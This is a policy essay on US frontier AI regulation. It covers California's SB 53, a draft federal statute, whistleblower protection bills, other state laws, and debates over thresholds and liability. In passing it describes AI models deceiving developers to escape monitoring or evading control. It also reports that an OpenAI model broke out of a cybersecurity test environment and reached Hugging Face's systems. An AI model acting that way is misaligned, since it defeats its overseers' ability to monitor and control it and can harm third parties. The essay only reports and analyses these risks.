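Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025. It applies to any "frontier developer," meaning a company that has trained or started training a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

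| What the developer provides | Which developers | When |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier AI framework, published online | Large | Reviewed at least once a year, with material changes and the reasons for them published within 30 days |
| A transparency report on a model, published online | All, but only large developers must summarize their risk assessments | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
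| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, sent confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Large | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| A report of a critical safety incident, sent to the same office | All | Within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

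The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies and how it weighs both when deciding whether to release the model. It must also explain how the developer uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. Finally, it must cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

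These duties concern "catastrophic risk." The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
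- The model carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could easily get from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

The act would probably not cover the worm from the earlier example, even if it did $2 billion of damage, because a criminal directed the model to write it. The act covers expert help from a model only with weapons of mass destruction, and it covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful supervision. This gap is surprising, since lawmakers have long worried about criminals using AI for hacking.

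The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights, its trained parameters, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report under this act that a foreign intelligence service had stolen a leading model's weights if nobody had yet been hurt.

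The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. That maximum is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as large. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so it sets no fine for those that ignore their duties under the law.

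Developers may redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. The public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized summary of them each year. The act also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

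Developers get no protection from lawsuits in return. The act leaves existing duties and remedies in place, so the hospital could still sue for negligence.

### What SB 53 leaves to developers

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out that SB 53 doesn't define an adequate risk assessment, specify any tests or stop a developer from releasing a model that fails the developer's own tests. An earlier version of the bill replaced SB 1047's shutdown requirement with a duty to disclose whether the developer could shut a model down, but the final act doesn't require even that disclosure.

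Large developers must still follow the frameworks they publish. A company breaks the law if it promises to withhold a model with certain capabilities until specified safeguards are in place, then releases the model without them. Ball calls this "pseudoregulatory" because the state enforces rules that each company writes for itself.

A developer can escape an inconvenient promise by changing it. The act allows 30 days to publish a material change, so a developer could apparently loosen its framework, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later. It could also promise little from the start. The act is therefore more likely to penalize a company that breaks a strict promise than one that made only vague promises. Public criticism is supposed to correct this by making a weak framework embarrassing.

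The act focuses on companies, but even a large developer's framework and transparency reports cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that builds a more capable model below this threshold can release it without a report. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models fell below the threshold although US government testers had found them much easier to hijack than comparable American models. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

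### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the threshold problem by regulating companies based on their spending. Their sample wording covers any company that spends more than $1 billion in a calendar year on frontier AI research and development. They accept that a law might combine spending with a computing threshold as a step toward dropping the computing threshold.

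Besides missing some powerful models, computing thresholds are hard to define. If a developer uses one model to produce training data for another, lawmakers must decide whether to count the computing power that produced the data. They must also decide how to count a failed training run that engineers restart from a saved copy, or a model that keeps learning after release. AI systems might also help design a more efficient successor that falls below the threshold. Lawmakers could settle these questions, but states might settle them differently, and developers would have a reason to keep their training just under the limit.

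Some dangers have little to do with any particular model. A company might fail to protect a secret technique that would let a foreign adversary build powerful models, or it might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where regulators supervise the bank itself because a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory through something its maker does.

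Regulating companies rather than models also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, and SB 53 requires a fresh report only for a "substantially modified" one. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or using, and report big decisions in between.

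Ball's best example is Safe Superintelligence, a company that spends heavily on research and plans to release nothing until it has built superintelligence. A spending threshold could cover it from the start, but SB 53 would treat it as a large developer only if its revenue passed $500 million, which is unlikely for a company with no products. Below that revenue, it would not have to publish a framework even if it trained a model far above the computing threshold, and it would not have to publish a transparency report until it released a model. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to send the state regular summaries of the risks inside the company.

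Companies might try to evade a spending threshold by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labor law already treat businesses under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious.

The harder problem is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they "do not have any very good answer" to this. The problem is awkward for Ball because his own case for oversight relies on how quickly capabilities become cheap. A spending threshold would cover the first company to build a model that can help make a biological weapon, but miss many of those that follow. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies will still pose distinctive risks, and that society should invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient.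 Their reply supports having entity-based rules but doesn't show that those rules are sufficient.

An entity-based trigger does not guarantee light regulation either. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it could trigger anything from basic disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face.

### Ball's draft federal statute

After California enacted SB 53, Ball (2025) proposed a federal law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, that combines disclosure with an entity-based trigger. It would have Congress declare that tort law is better suited than fixed regulations or licenses to governing a fast-changing technology. This departs sharply from his safe harbor proposal of April 2025, and on Hyperdimensional he acknowledges a "change of heart" about the common law. He now thinks it will probably serve the country well for at least a few years, although lawmakers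 may eventually need to change AI liability profoundly.

Under Section 4 of the draft, courts deciding lawsuits would have to consider how the developer distributed the model and whether anyone had "material control" of the system when it caused harm. Material control means both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or modify the system in that situation. In the worm case, a developer that ran the model on its own servers might have had such control, while a developer whose weights the criminal had downloaded probably would not. But the section creates no defense or presumption and doesn't change the burden of proof, and a sensible court would probably consider both factors anyway.

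Section 5 would require two kinds of disclosure from two overlapping groups of companies. The first is a model specification, which describes how a developer wants its models to behave. It would list the rules a model must never break, its usual behavior when instructions are unclear, and whose instructions prevail when the developer, a business customer and a user disagree. An annex would describe protections for children. This duty would apply to developers of language models made mainly for children, and to developers that have at least 25 million monthly users in the United States and whose products minors might foreseeably use.

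The second document is a safety and security framework, much like the one in SB 53. Any company that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the previous 36 months would have to publish one. This would cover more companies than the sample wording that Ball wrote with Ramakrishnan, which required $1 billion of spending in a single year. On Hyperdimensional, Ball contrasts Safe Superintelligence with Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots. Character.AI probably has enough users to need a model specification but spends too little on research to need a safety framework.

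The draft would require more detail than SB 53 in several places. In its framework, a company would have to state the conditions under which it would stop training or releasing a model, name the people responsible for safety, and explain how far outsiders could reproduce its tests. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, compared with 50 in SB 53, but it includes any cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage, whether or not a person directed it. Theft of unreleased model weights would count as a safety incident even if nobody was hurt.

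The draft is weaker than SB 53 in other respects. SB 53 sets deadlines for developers to report incidents to the state, whereas Ball would have each developer write its own reporting commitments into its framework. His draft also doesn't expressly require companies to follow their frameworks. A company that ignored its published framework might still face a deception claim, because section 8 gives enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. The FTC could seek civil penalties and court orders, and write limited rules on matters such as how to count users. The Commerce Department could recognize qualified outside evaluators, but developers would not have to hire them.

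Section 6 would bar states for three years from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. The bar would apply only to the extent that those laws regulated how developers build, train, test or release models. States could still regulate how schools, doctors and employers use AI, and could apply general laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection.

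The ban on state disclosure rules explicitly covers rules about safety assessments. States also could not "enforce" such rules, so the draft would probably suspend much of SB 53, though California could argue that an existing law imposes no "new" obligation. After three years, the states would regain their powers and the federal disclosure duties would remain.

### How conservatives who expect AGI received SB 53

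Ball wrote most of what conservatives who expect AGI published about SB 53 in 2025. That August, while the bill still required audits, he assessed it alongside New York's RAISE Act in *What's up with the States?*, published in Hyperdimensional. He called the drafters' restraint "worthy of applause" and praised both bills for focusing on the largest companies and letting developers choose their own technical methods. He also hoped the United States could encourage other governments to follow the bills' approach instead of the European Union's more demanding code of practice.

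He objected that the bills focused on biological weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers, which he did not think were the main AI risks affecting the public at the time. He thought SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident could produce a flood of reports, because it seemed to include any attempt by a model to deceive its developer. He expected audits to turn into box-checking and make safety plans less substantive. He also worried that later legislatures would turn disclosure rules into prescriptive regulation, and that a law written for digital systems might govern robots almost by accident.

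The final act met two of these objections. It dropped the audits, and it counts deception as an incident only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is close to the wording Ball had suggested. In early September, Ball told Transformer he doubted mandatory disclosures would make ordinary Americans trust AI companies more, but added "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing."

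Ball approved of the content of the rules but not of leaving them to the states. In August he described the growing number of state AI bills as a problem of uncertain size. By autumn he called state-led policy an enormous risk and proposed putting a version of SB 53's disclosure rules into federal law while stopping states from writing their own. He has been consistent about disclosure since the SB 1047 veto, and his doubts about the final SB 53 mostly concern what legislatures might do next.

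The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) republished Ball's August essay, *What's Up With the States?* (dated August 21, 2025). Publishing a fellow's essay doesn't commit FAI to its conclusions, and FAI doesn't appear to have taken a position on SB 53 that year. Hammond doesn't appear to have commented on the bill in 2025 either. His 2024 theses supported safety testing and disclosure for frontier labs, so he might well approve of the bill's content, but they don't show what he thinks of California enacting it.

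Other supporters of light regulation disagreed about the act. The libertarian Reason Foundation approved of its limited scope in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, but said its value would depend on how California implemented it and whether the state kept its definition of the frontier up to date. The American Innovators Network (2025), which represents smaller technology companies, said the day after the signing that it shared the aim of greater transparency, but objected that state laws could leave companies with 50 sets of rules.

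Neil Chilson objected to the substance of SB 53. In Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, he found the bill much less onerous than SB 1047 but thought the risks were small and the costs outweighed the benefits for companies of every size. Ball, by contrast, finds the same risks "believable enough" to justify modest rules. Chilson also argued that the revenue threshold contradicts the bill's purpose, since a powerful model is no safer when a small company trains it. This criticism is fair, and the legislators partly conceded it by writing that smaller companies might need further legislation.

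The act requires a report when a developer itself releases a model, so Chilson's fear that developers would have to publish a new one whenever a stranger altered their model is less convincing. A reader of the newsletter raised a better question about companies that fine-tune someone else's model. Because the act counts the original training run toward the computing threshold, such a company might become a frontier developer after doing very little training of its own. The act doesn't clearly exclude these companies, although Chilson thought it did.

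### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and argues that together they set a national standard in practice, because frontier developers operate in all three states. This weakens the objection that state laws would impose incompatible rules, at least for frontier safety. Ball's broader concern about the number of state AI laws on other subjects still applies.

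Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires an outside audit, unlike New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes audits as the main difference between the Illinois law and the other two. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois can also fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation. California's maximum is $1 million for any violation.

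Ball had warned that legislatures would find it easy to add requirements to a disclosure law. Illinois added some within ten months of SB 53, though its law still lets developers release models without permission. The law takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later, so nobody can yet tell whether audits will produce the box-checking that Ball expects.

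## The case for protecting employees who report AI dangers

Disclosure laws rely on developers to describe their own risks honestly. Employees can often tell when a company's account is false, and they may see dangers that no law requires the company to disclose. But an employee who speaks up may lose their job and a lot of money. Whistleblower laws reduce that risk by making retaliation illegal, but most of them protect only people who report illegal acts, and many AI dangers don't involve anything illegal.

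No general federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. Congress has usually protected them only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as shareholder fraud. Federal employees are also protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry, but only when they report violations of law. New York's also covers reports of serious danger to public health or safety.

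In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

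### The OpenAI exit agreements

In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign unusually strict agreements, which barred them from criticizing the company or telling anyone they had signed. William Saunders, a former safety researcher there, told a Senate hearing that people who refused would lose all their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, refused a lifelong ban on disparaging the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

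That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that existing whistleblower laws would not protect them enough because those laws deal mainly with lawbreaking and many of the dangers that worried them were "not yet regulated." A law that solved only one of these problems would leave many people silent, because an employee with a legal right to report a danger may still say nothing if the company can take back years of pay.

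That year, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the agreements. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, says the controversy helped persuade lawmakers that AI workers needed their own law.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced that bill, S. 1792, in May 2025. Two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, sponsored it with the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Two Californians, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, led the companion bill in the House, H.R. 3460. Coons said that technology companies know far more about the dangers of their products than regulators, independent researchers or the public do (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025).

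The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no threshold for computing power, revenue or research spending. It would therefore cover Safe Superintelligence, which has no products, and also a hospital that uses an AI system to make diagnoses. Workers could report two kinds of problem:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a security failure that could let someone, including a foreign government, steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art.
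- An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The second half of the definition of "AI violation" covers dangers even if they are not illegal, which fills the gap that the open letter described. A worker who turns out to be wrong is still protected if the belief was reasonable.

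Protection also depends on who receives the report. The bill covers reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, and any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, it covers reports to a supervisor or to anyone the worker reasonably believes can investigate or fix the problem. It does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper or posts a warning online.

An employer may not fire, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass a worker for making a protected report. The ban also covers the terms that apply after someone leaves, which matters when a company still controls a former employee's shares. A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. The worker would have to show only that the report contributed to the punishment, and the burden of proof would then shift to the employer. If the department had not reached a final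 decision within 180 days, the worker could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury.

A worker who won would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not hold a worker to an agreement to settle disputes in private arbitration before going to court.

The bill went to the Senate's labor committee, and 22 groups wrote to the chairman in June 2025 to support it. A year later Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The draft Great American AI Act also included whistleblower protections, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. The original bill was still pending in late 2026.

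### What SB 53 gives employees

California acted first, with narrower protections. SB 53 builds on the state's general whistleblower law, so any employee of a frontier developer is protected when reporting a violation of the act, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk, an unreported safety incident or a failure to follow the company's own framework. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* considers this the act's main success because it lets employees correct what their companies tell the public, although only by reporting to the authorities.

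The rules are tighter for reporting dangers that involve no violation of the law. SB 53 protects only "covered employees," defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A court could read this to mean a small safety team or to include everyone who works on information security. Covered employees may report a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly, with a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. By contrast, New York's general whistleblower law covers serious danger to even one person.

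Covered employees can report concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The act does not define "federal authority," and the term may not include members of Congress.

Large developers must also set up an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its response and brief its directors every quarter. The federal bill lacks this useful feature, which keeps executives from hiding a warning from the board. But if only a few people may use the channel, the company can probably guess who wrote a report, and the act does not forbid it from trying to find out.

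SB 53 is also stronger than the federal bill on silencing agreements. The federal bill would stop a company from enforcing one against a protected whistleblower, but SB 53 prohibits developers from even adopting such a contract or policy, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. The government penalty for retaliation is small, at up to $10,000 per violation. Lawsuits are more likely to deter retaliation, because an employee who sues can win damages, legal fees and a court order against the company.

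These protections depend on SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. By that count, only OpenAI had to provide the anonymous channel.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, directors and corporate officers as well as all employees. Legislators removed contractors, directors and officers from the bill between September 2 and 5, 2025, just before the final votes. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, pointed out that AI companies often have more contractors than employees, and that federal laws for aviation, railroads and car manufacturing cover contractors. The experts who advised Newsom had also recommended covering contractors. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents technology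 whistleblowers and had supported an early draft, called the change concerning.

Senator Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments, but he defended the act as a bold step because it protects people who report unsafe practices that may be lawful. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had worried about their trade secrets and public image, and that the more people the act protected, the more of them might use it unfairly. These concerns are a reason to limit what people may reveal and to whom, but a poor reason to leave out contractors, who often do the same work as employees and see the same secrets.

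Winshell's article also says that SB 53 protects most warnings only after someone has been hurt. That seems to be a misreading. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable one, so a covered employee can report the danger before any harm occurs.

### One danger and two workers

Suppose a large California developer is about to release a model without testing whether it could help a novice make a lethal virus. No law requires the test, and the company's framework does not promise it. A staff safety engineer and a contractor who tests models for the company both raise the problem with a manager, who ignores them. Each then warns the FBI, and the company dismisses them both. The table gives the result under each law for this case and some variations.

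| Who reports what | California law, including SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer reports the virus danger | Protects the engineer, if there was reasonable cause to believe the danger met the catastrophic threshold | Protects the engineer, if it was reasonable to believe the company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| The contractor reports the virus danger | No protection, unless a court decides that the contractor was really an employee | Same protection as the engineer |
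| The engineer reports that criminals could use the model to write a destructive worm | No protection, however great the damage | Protects the engineer on the same terms as for the virus |
| Any employee reports that the company skipped a test its framework promised | Protects the employee, because this violates SB 53 | Protects the employee only if the company also broke federal law or left a serious danger unaddressed |
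| An unpaid academic reports the virus danger | No protection | No protection |

The engineer's case is harder than the table suggests because nobody has run the test. Both laws require a "specific" danger, and the engineer can describe only what the model might do. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft of SB 53, says employees would need a crystal ball to know that a risk was large enough. The law requires only reasonable cause, not proof of how many people would die, but that may not reassure an engineer deciding whether to risk a career.

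Read literally, the federal bill also might not protect a worker's first warning about a danger, which is the one a company most needs to hear. In the example, the manager has already ignored the problem, so the company has failed to respond. If the engineer had just discovered the danger and gone straight to the manager, the company would not yet have failed at anything. The bill does not have this problem with security vulnerabilities, because a worker can report one whether or not the company already knew of it.

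### Why people wary of regulation like the idea

A whistleblower law requires no new agency, since the Labor Department already handles similar complaints from other industries. It sets no technical standards and delays no release. A company that never punishes a worker for speaking up would pay almost nothing to comply. Legislators also don't have to predict which dangers will matter, because employees who work closely with the systems can report whatever worries them.

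This last advantage matters most to people who expect AGI soon. The most capable systems are usually those that companies are still testing or using internally, and employees may be the only people who know what those systems can do.

The weakness of this approach is that nobody may act on a warning. California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear power to make a company change course. The federal bill would not require anyone to investigate a report or give anyone new authority to stop a lawful but dangerous project. It would make reports more likely, but any response would depend on existing law and Congress.

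Grassley has made the free-market case most directly. In an interview quoted in the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *ICYMI* release, he said that protecting whistleblowers does not conflict with his support for pro-business policies, because government is legitimately "a referee within the free enterprise system." He also said that agreements that keep people from talking to Congress violate free speech. These arguments do not depend on a forecast about AGI, and they apply to AI a view he has long held about government and other industries.

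The other Republican sponsors came to the bill from different positions. Hawley already favored regulating AI and had proposed a framework for federal legislation with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The two also led the 2024 hearing at which Saunders described OpenAI's agreements. Blackburn's reasons for supporting the bill can't be inferred from her sponsorship alone.

Obernolte led the House companion, but the FRONTIER Act, which he introduced with the Democrat Lori Trahan in July 2026, left out the whistleblower protections in his earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls this odd, because the bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially to the Commerce Department. An employee could use that channel and have no federal protection against being fired for it. Obernolte may just have wanted a shorter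 bill, since the FRONTIER Act also dropped the draft's sections on research and the workforce.

In October 2024, Ball and Kokotajlo proposed whistleblower protections in Time magazine as one of four ways to make frontier AI development more transparent. They disagree about much else in AI policy, so their agreement here suggests that the idea appeals to people with very different views. But the disclosure section of Ball's 2025 draft statute does not protect an employee who reports that a company's published framework is false. This omission is significant because the draft relies on companies' own accounts of their safety practices.

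Neither Hammond nor the Foundation for American Innovation appears to have taken a position on Grassley's bill, and the foundation was not among the 22 supporting groups that the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley listed. Some social conservatives want much more than whistleblower protection. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, signed a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders that demanded binding safety standards and mandatory audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The letter said whistleblower protections deserved attention but did not include them among its minimum demands.

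### Trade secrets, leaks and vague terms

A worker who explains why a model is dangerous may have to reveal how it works. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets but argues that the federal bill protects more people than SB 53 while still respecting that interest. The bill's limited list of recipients supports this view, since an employee could not use the bill to justify giving a training method to a competitor or a journalist. Grassley likewise says that the bill would not end companies' right to confidentiality.

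Leaks could also endanger the public. An employee might send a congressional office details of an unrepaired security hole, or a working method for defeating a model's safeguards against biological weapons. The bill covers only "lawful" acts, so it would not excuse someone who disclosed classified information illegally or stole a model's weights. But it sets no rules for how recipients must store what they receive. California's SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. Congress could go further by creating a secure channel for technical details. Security is also one of the best arguments for the bill, because an employee may be the first to notice that a foreign intelligence service could steal a leading model.

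The vaguest words in the bill are "failure to appropriately respond." Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill, but in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* they want Congress to delete those words. They say that no other federal whistleblower law contains this condition and that courts would need years to settle its meaning. Until then, a company could point to any response, such as a single meeting about the problem, and argue that the worker had no protection. The rest of the phrase, "substantial and specific danger," is much clearer because courts have interpreted it for three decades in cases about federal employees.

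Gitau and colleagues also say that the wording would make a whistleblower prove both the danger and the company's poor response. This overstates the problem, since the bill requires only a reasonable belief. Their proposed deletion would still improve the bill, because it would protect the engineer who gives the first warning.

Employers also have reason to dislike vague terms, because a worker who expects to be fired for poor performance could report a doubtful danger and then claim retaliation. Under the bill, the employer can defend itself by showing that it would have dismissed the worker anyway, but proving this takes time and money. The bill's broad definition of AI also exposes many ordinary businesses to such claims. Conservatives who want to limit the burden could restrict the bill to frontier developers, but they would then need a threshold to define those developers, and such thresholds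 have caused much trouble elsewhere.

### What advocates asked Congress to change

In August 2026, when several bills before Congress included whistleblower protections, Sayidali and colleagues asked for three changes. The first concerns agreements that silence people before they make a report. A worker who doesn't know that an agreement is unenforceable, or who can't afford to fight it, will obey it anyway. The Securities and Exchange Commission addressed this problem in finance with a rule that makes it illegal to impose such an agreement, even if nobody has tried to report anything. One company paid an $18 million penalty under the rule in 2024. SB 53 already takes a similar approach for covered employees.

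The second change would protect outsiders who test models without pay. The federal bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it leaves out academics and volunteers who search for flaws. A developer can cut off their access when they find something embarrassing. Gitau and colleagues point out that employees of independent testing organizations would be protected from their own employer, but probably not from the developer whose model they test. They suggest covering anyone to whom a developer has given access to a private system under a written agreement. This limit seems sensible because it would cover the most important testers without giving every chatbot user a claim against the developer.

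The third change concerns equity. Gitau and colleagues cite figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If the company illegally fired such an engineer and the case took a year, the doubled award for lost pay would be about $557,000 counting only cash salary, or about $1.1 million counting equity too. Courts have not settled whether equity counts. Neither figure covers shares that the engineer earned in earlier years and the company now threatens to take back, as happened to Kokotajlo. Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence to the bill that expressly treats such a threat as retaliation.

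These three changes would fit Grassley's free-market argument fairly well, because they stop companies from buying or forcing silence without regulating how they build AI. Some of Gitau and colleagues' July proposals are easier for deregulators to accept than others. They would protect workers whose employers threaten to withdraw support for their visas, and would presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report. The presumption addresses the difficulty of establishing why a company punished someone. For example, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and gave an unrelated reason that she disputes. Outsiders have little chance of knowing which account is true.

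Gitau and colleagues also propose prison sentences for managers who knowingly and willfully retaliate, and fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue per violation. A company with revenue of $5 billion could be fined up to $50 million for each violation. These penalties would probably reduce Republican support for the bill.

Gitau and colleagues' most contentious proposal would protect workers who warn the public through the press if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. The protection would not cover classified information. They present this as an alternative to heavier regulation, since companies could develop AI freely as long as their employees could report dangers. But the proposal would also remove the main safeguard for trade secrets, because a worker who reasonably but mistakenly believed that a danger was imminent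 could publish confidential information, and the company could not make it secret again.

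## The cases for no new rules and for binding government standards

An employee's warning does little good if no official has the power to act on it. Some people conclude that the federal government should set safety standards for frontier AI and stop dangerous releases itself. Others think courts and existing agencies already have the powers they need, and that even modest disclosure rules would do more harm than good.

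### Why existing law might be enough

Adam Thierer, a scholar at the free-market R Street Institute, has for more than a decade defended "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to try new technologies and that anyone who wants to restrict one in advance should have to show that it will cause serious harm. He would judge AI systems by what they do and let developers build them as they like. Laws on fraud, civil rights, consumer protection and product safety already apply when businesses or criminals use AI, and he argues that the agencies that supervise cars, medicines and banks know those fields better than a new AI regulator would.

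In the worm example, the customer has committed a crime and the hospital can already sue the developer. Relying on existing law works best for harms that are common, visible and small enough for someone to pay for, and less well for preventing disasters. Thierer points to regulators' power to recall dangerous products, but no federal agency has clear authority to recall a general-purpose AI model, so on that point his comparison supports a new law.

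David Sacks has made the most prominent political case for relying on existing law. He was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Sacks answered that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline developers. He also accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel," and of seeking an approval process that would replace product liability. The conservative site Townhall covered his reply approvingly in Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big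 AI's Bluff* (2026). Sacks also thinks the fears are exaggerated. "This is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

Sacks relies heavily on product liability, which may not cover AI models in the United States. Constantin notes that the European Union, by contrast, treats standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9, 2026, so a victim has to prove a defect but not carelessness. Sacks trusts the courts more than Ball did in April 2025, although both distrust regulators.

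His advice to slow down voluntarily is also hard for companies to act on. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, and antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products.

### What new rules might lead to

Opponents of new rules also worry, as Ball does, that a first law will lead to more. Legislators who start by requiring disclosure may later want minimum standards, then auditors, and eventually the power to block a model that fails. Illinois's audit requirement is already a step in that direction.

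Amodei's views have moved in the same direction. In June 2025 he argued for transparency rules. A year later he wanted mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November 2026 he wanted the government to be able to stop a company from training a model. Anyone who accepted disclosure in 2025 as a stable compromise has reason to be uneasy. But Amodei asked for more because he thought AI had become more dangerous, and a legislature would have to vote for each new power. His example is some evidence that supporters of disclosure may soon want stricter rules, and weaker evidence that disclosure laws expand by themselves.

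A second worry is cost. Lawyers, auditors and safety staff cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so the burden falls hardest on companies trying to catch up. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, acknowledged to CNBC that constant oversight of banks is expensive and may strengthen the big firms that can absorb the expense, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026).

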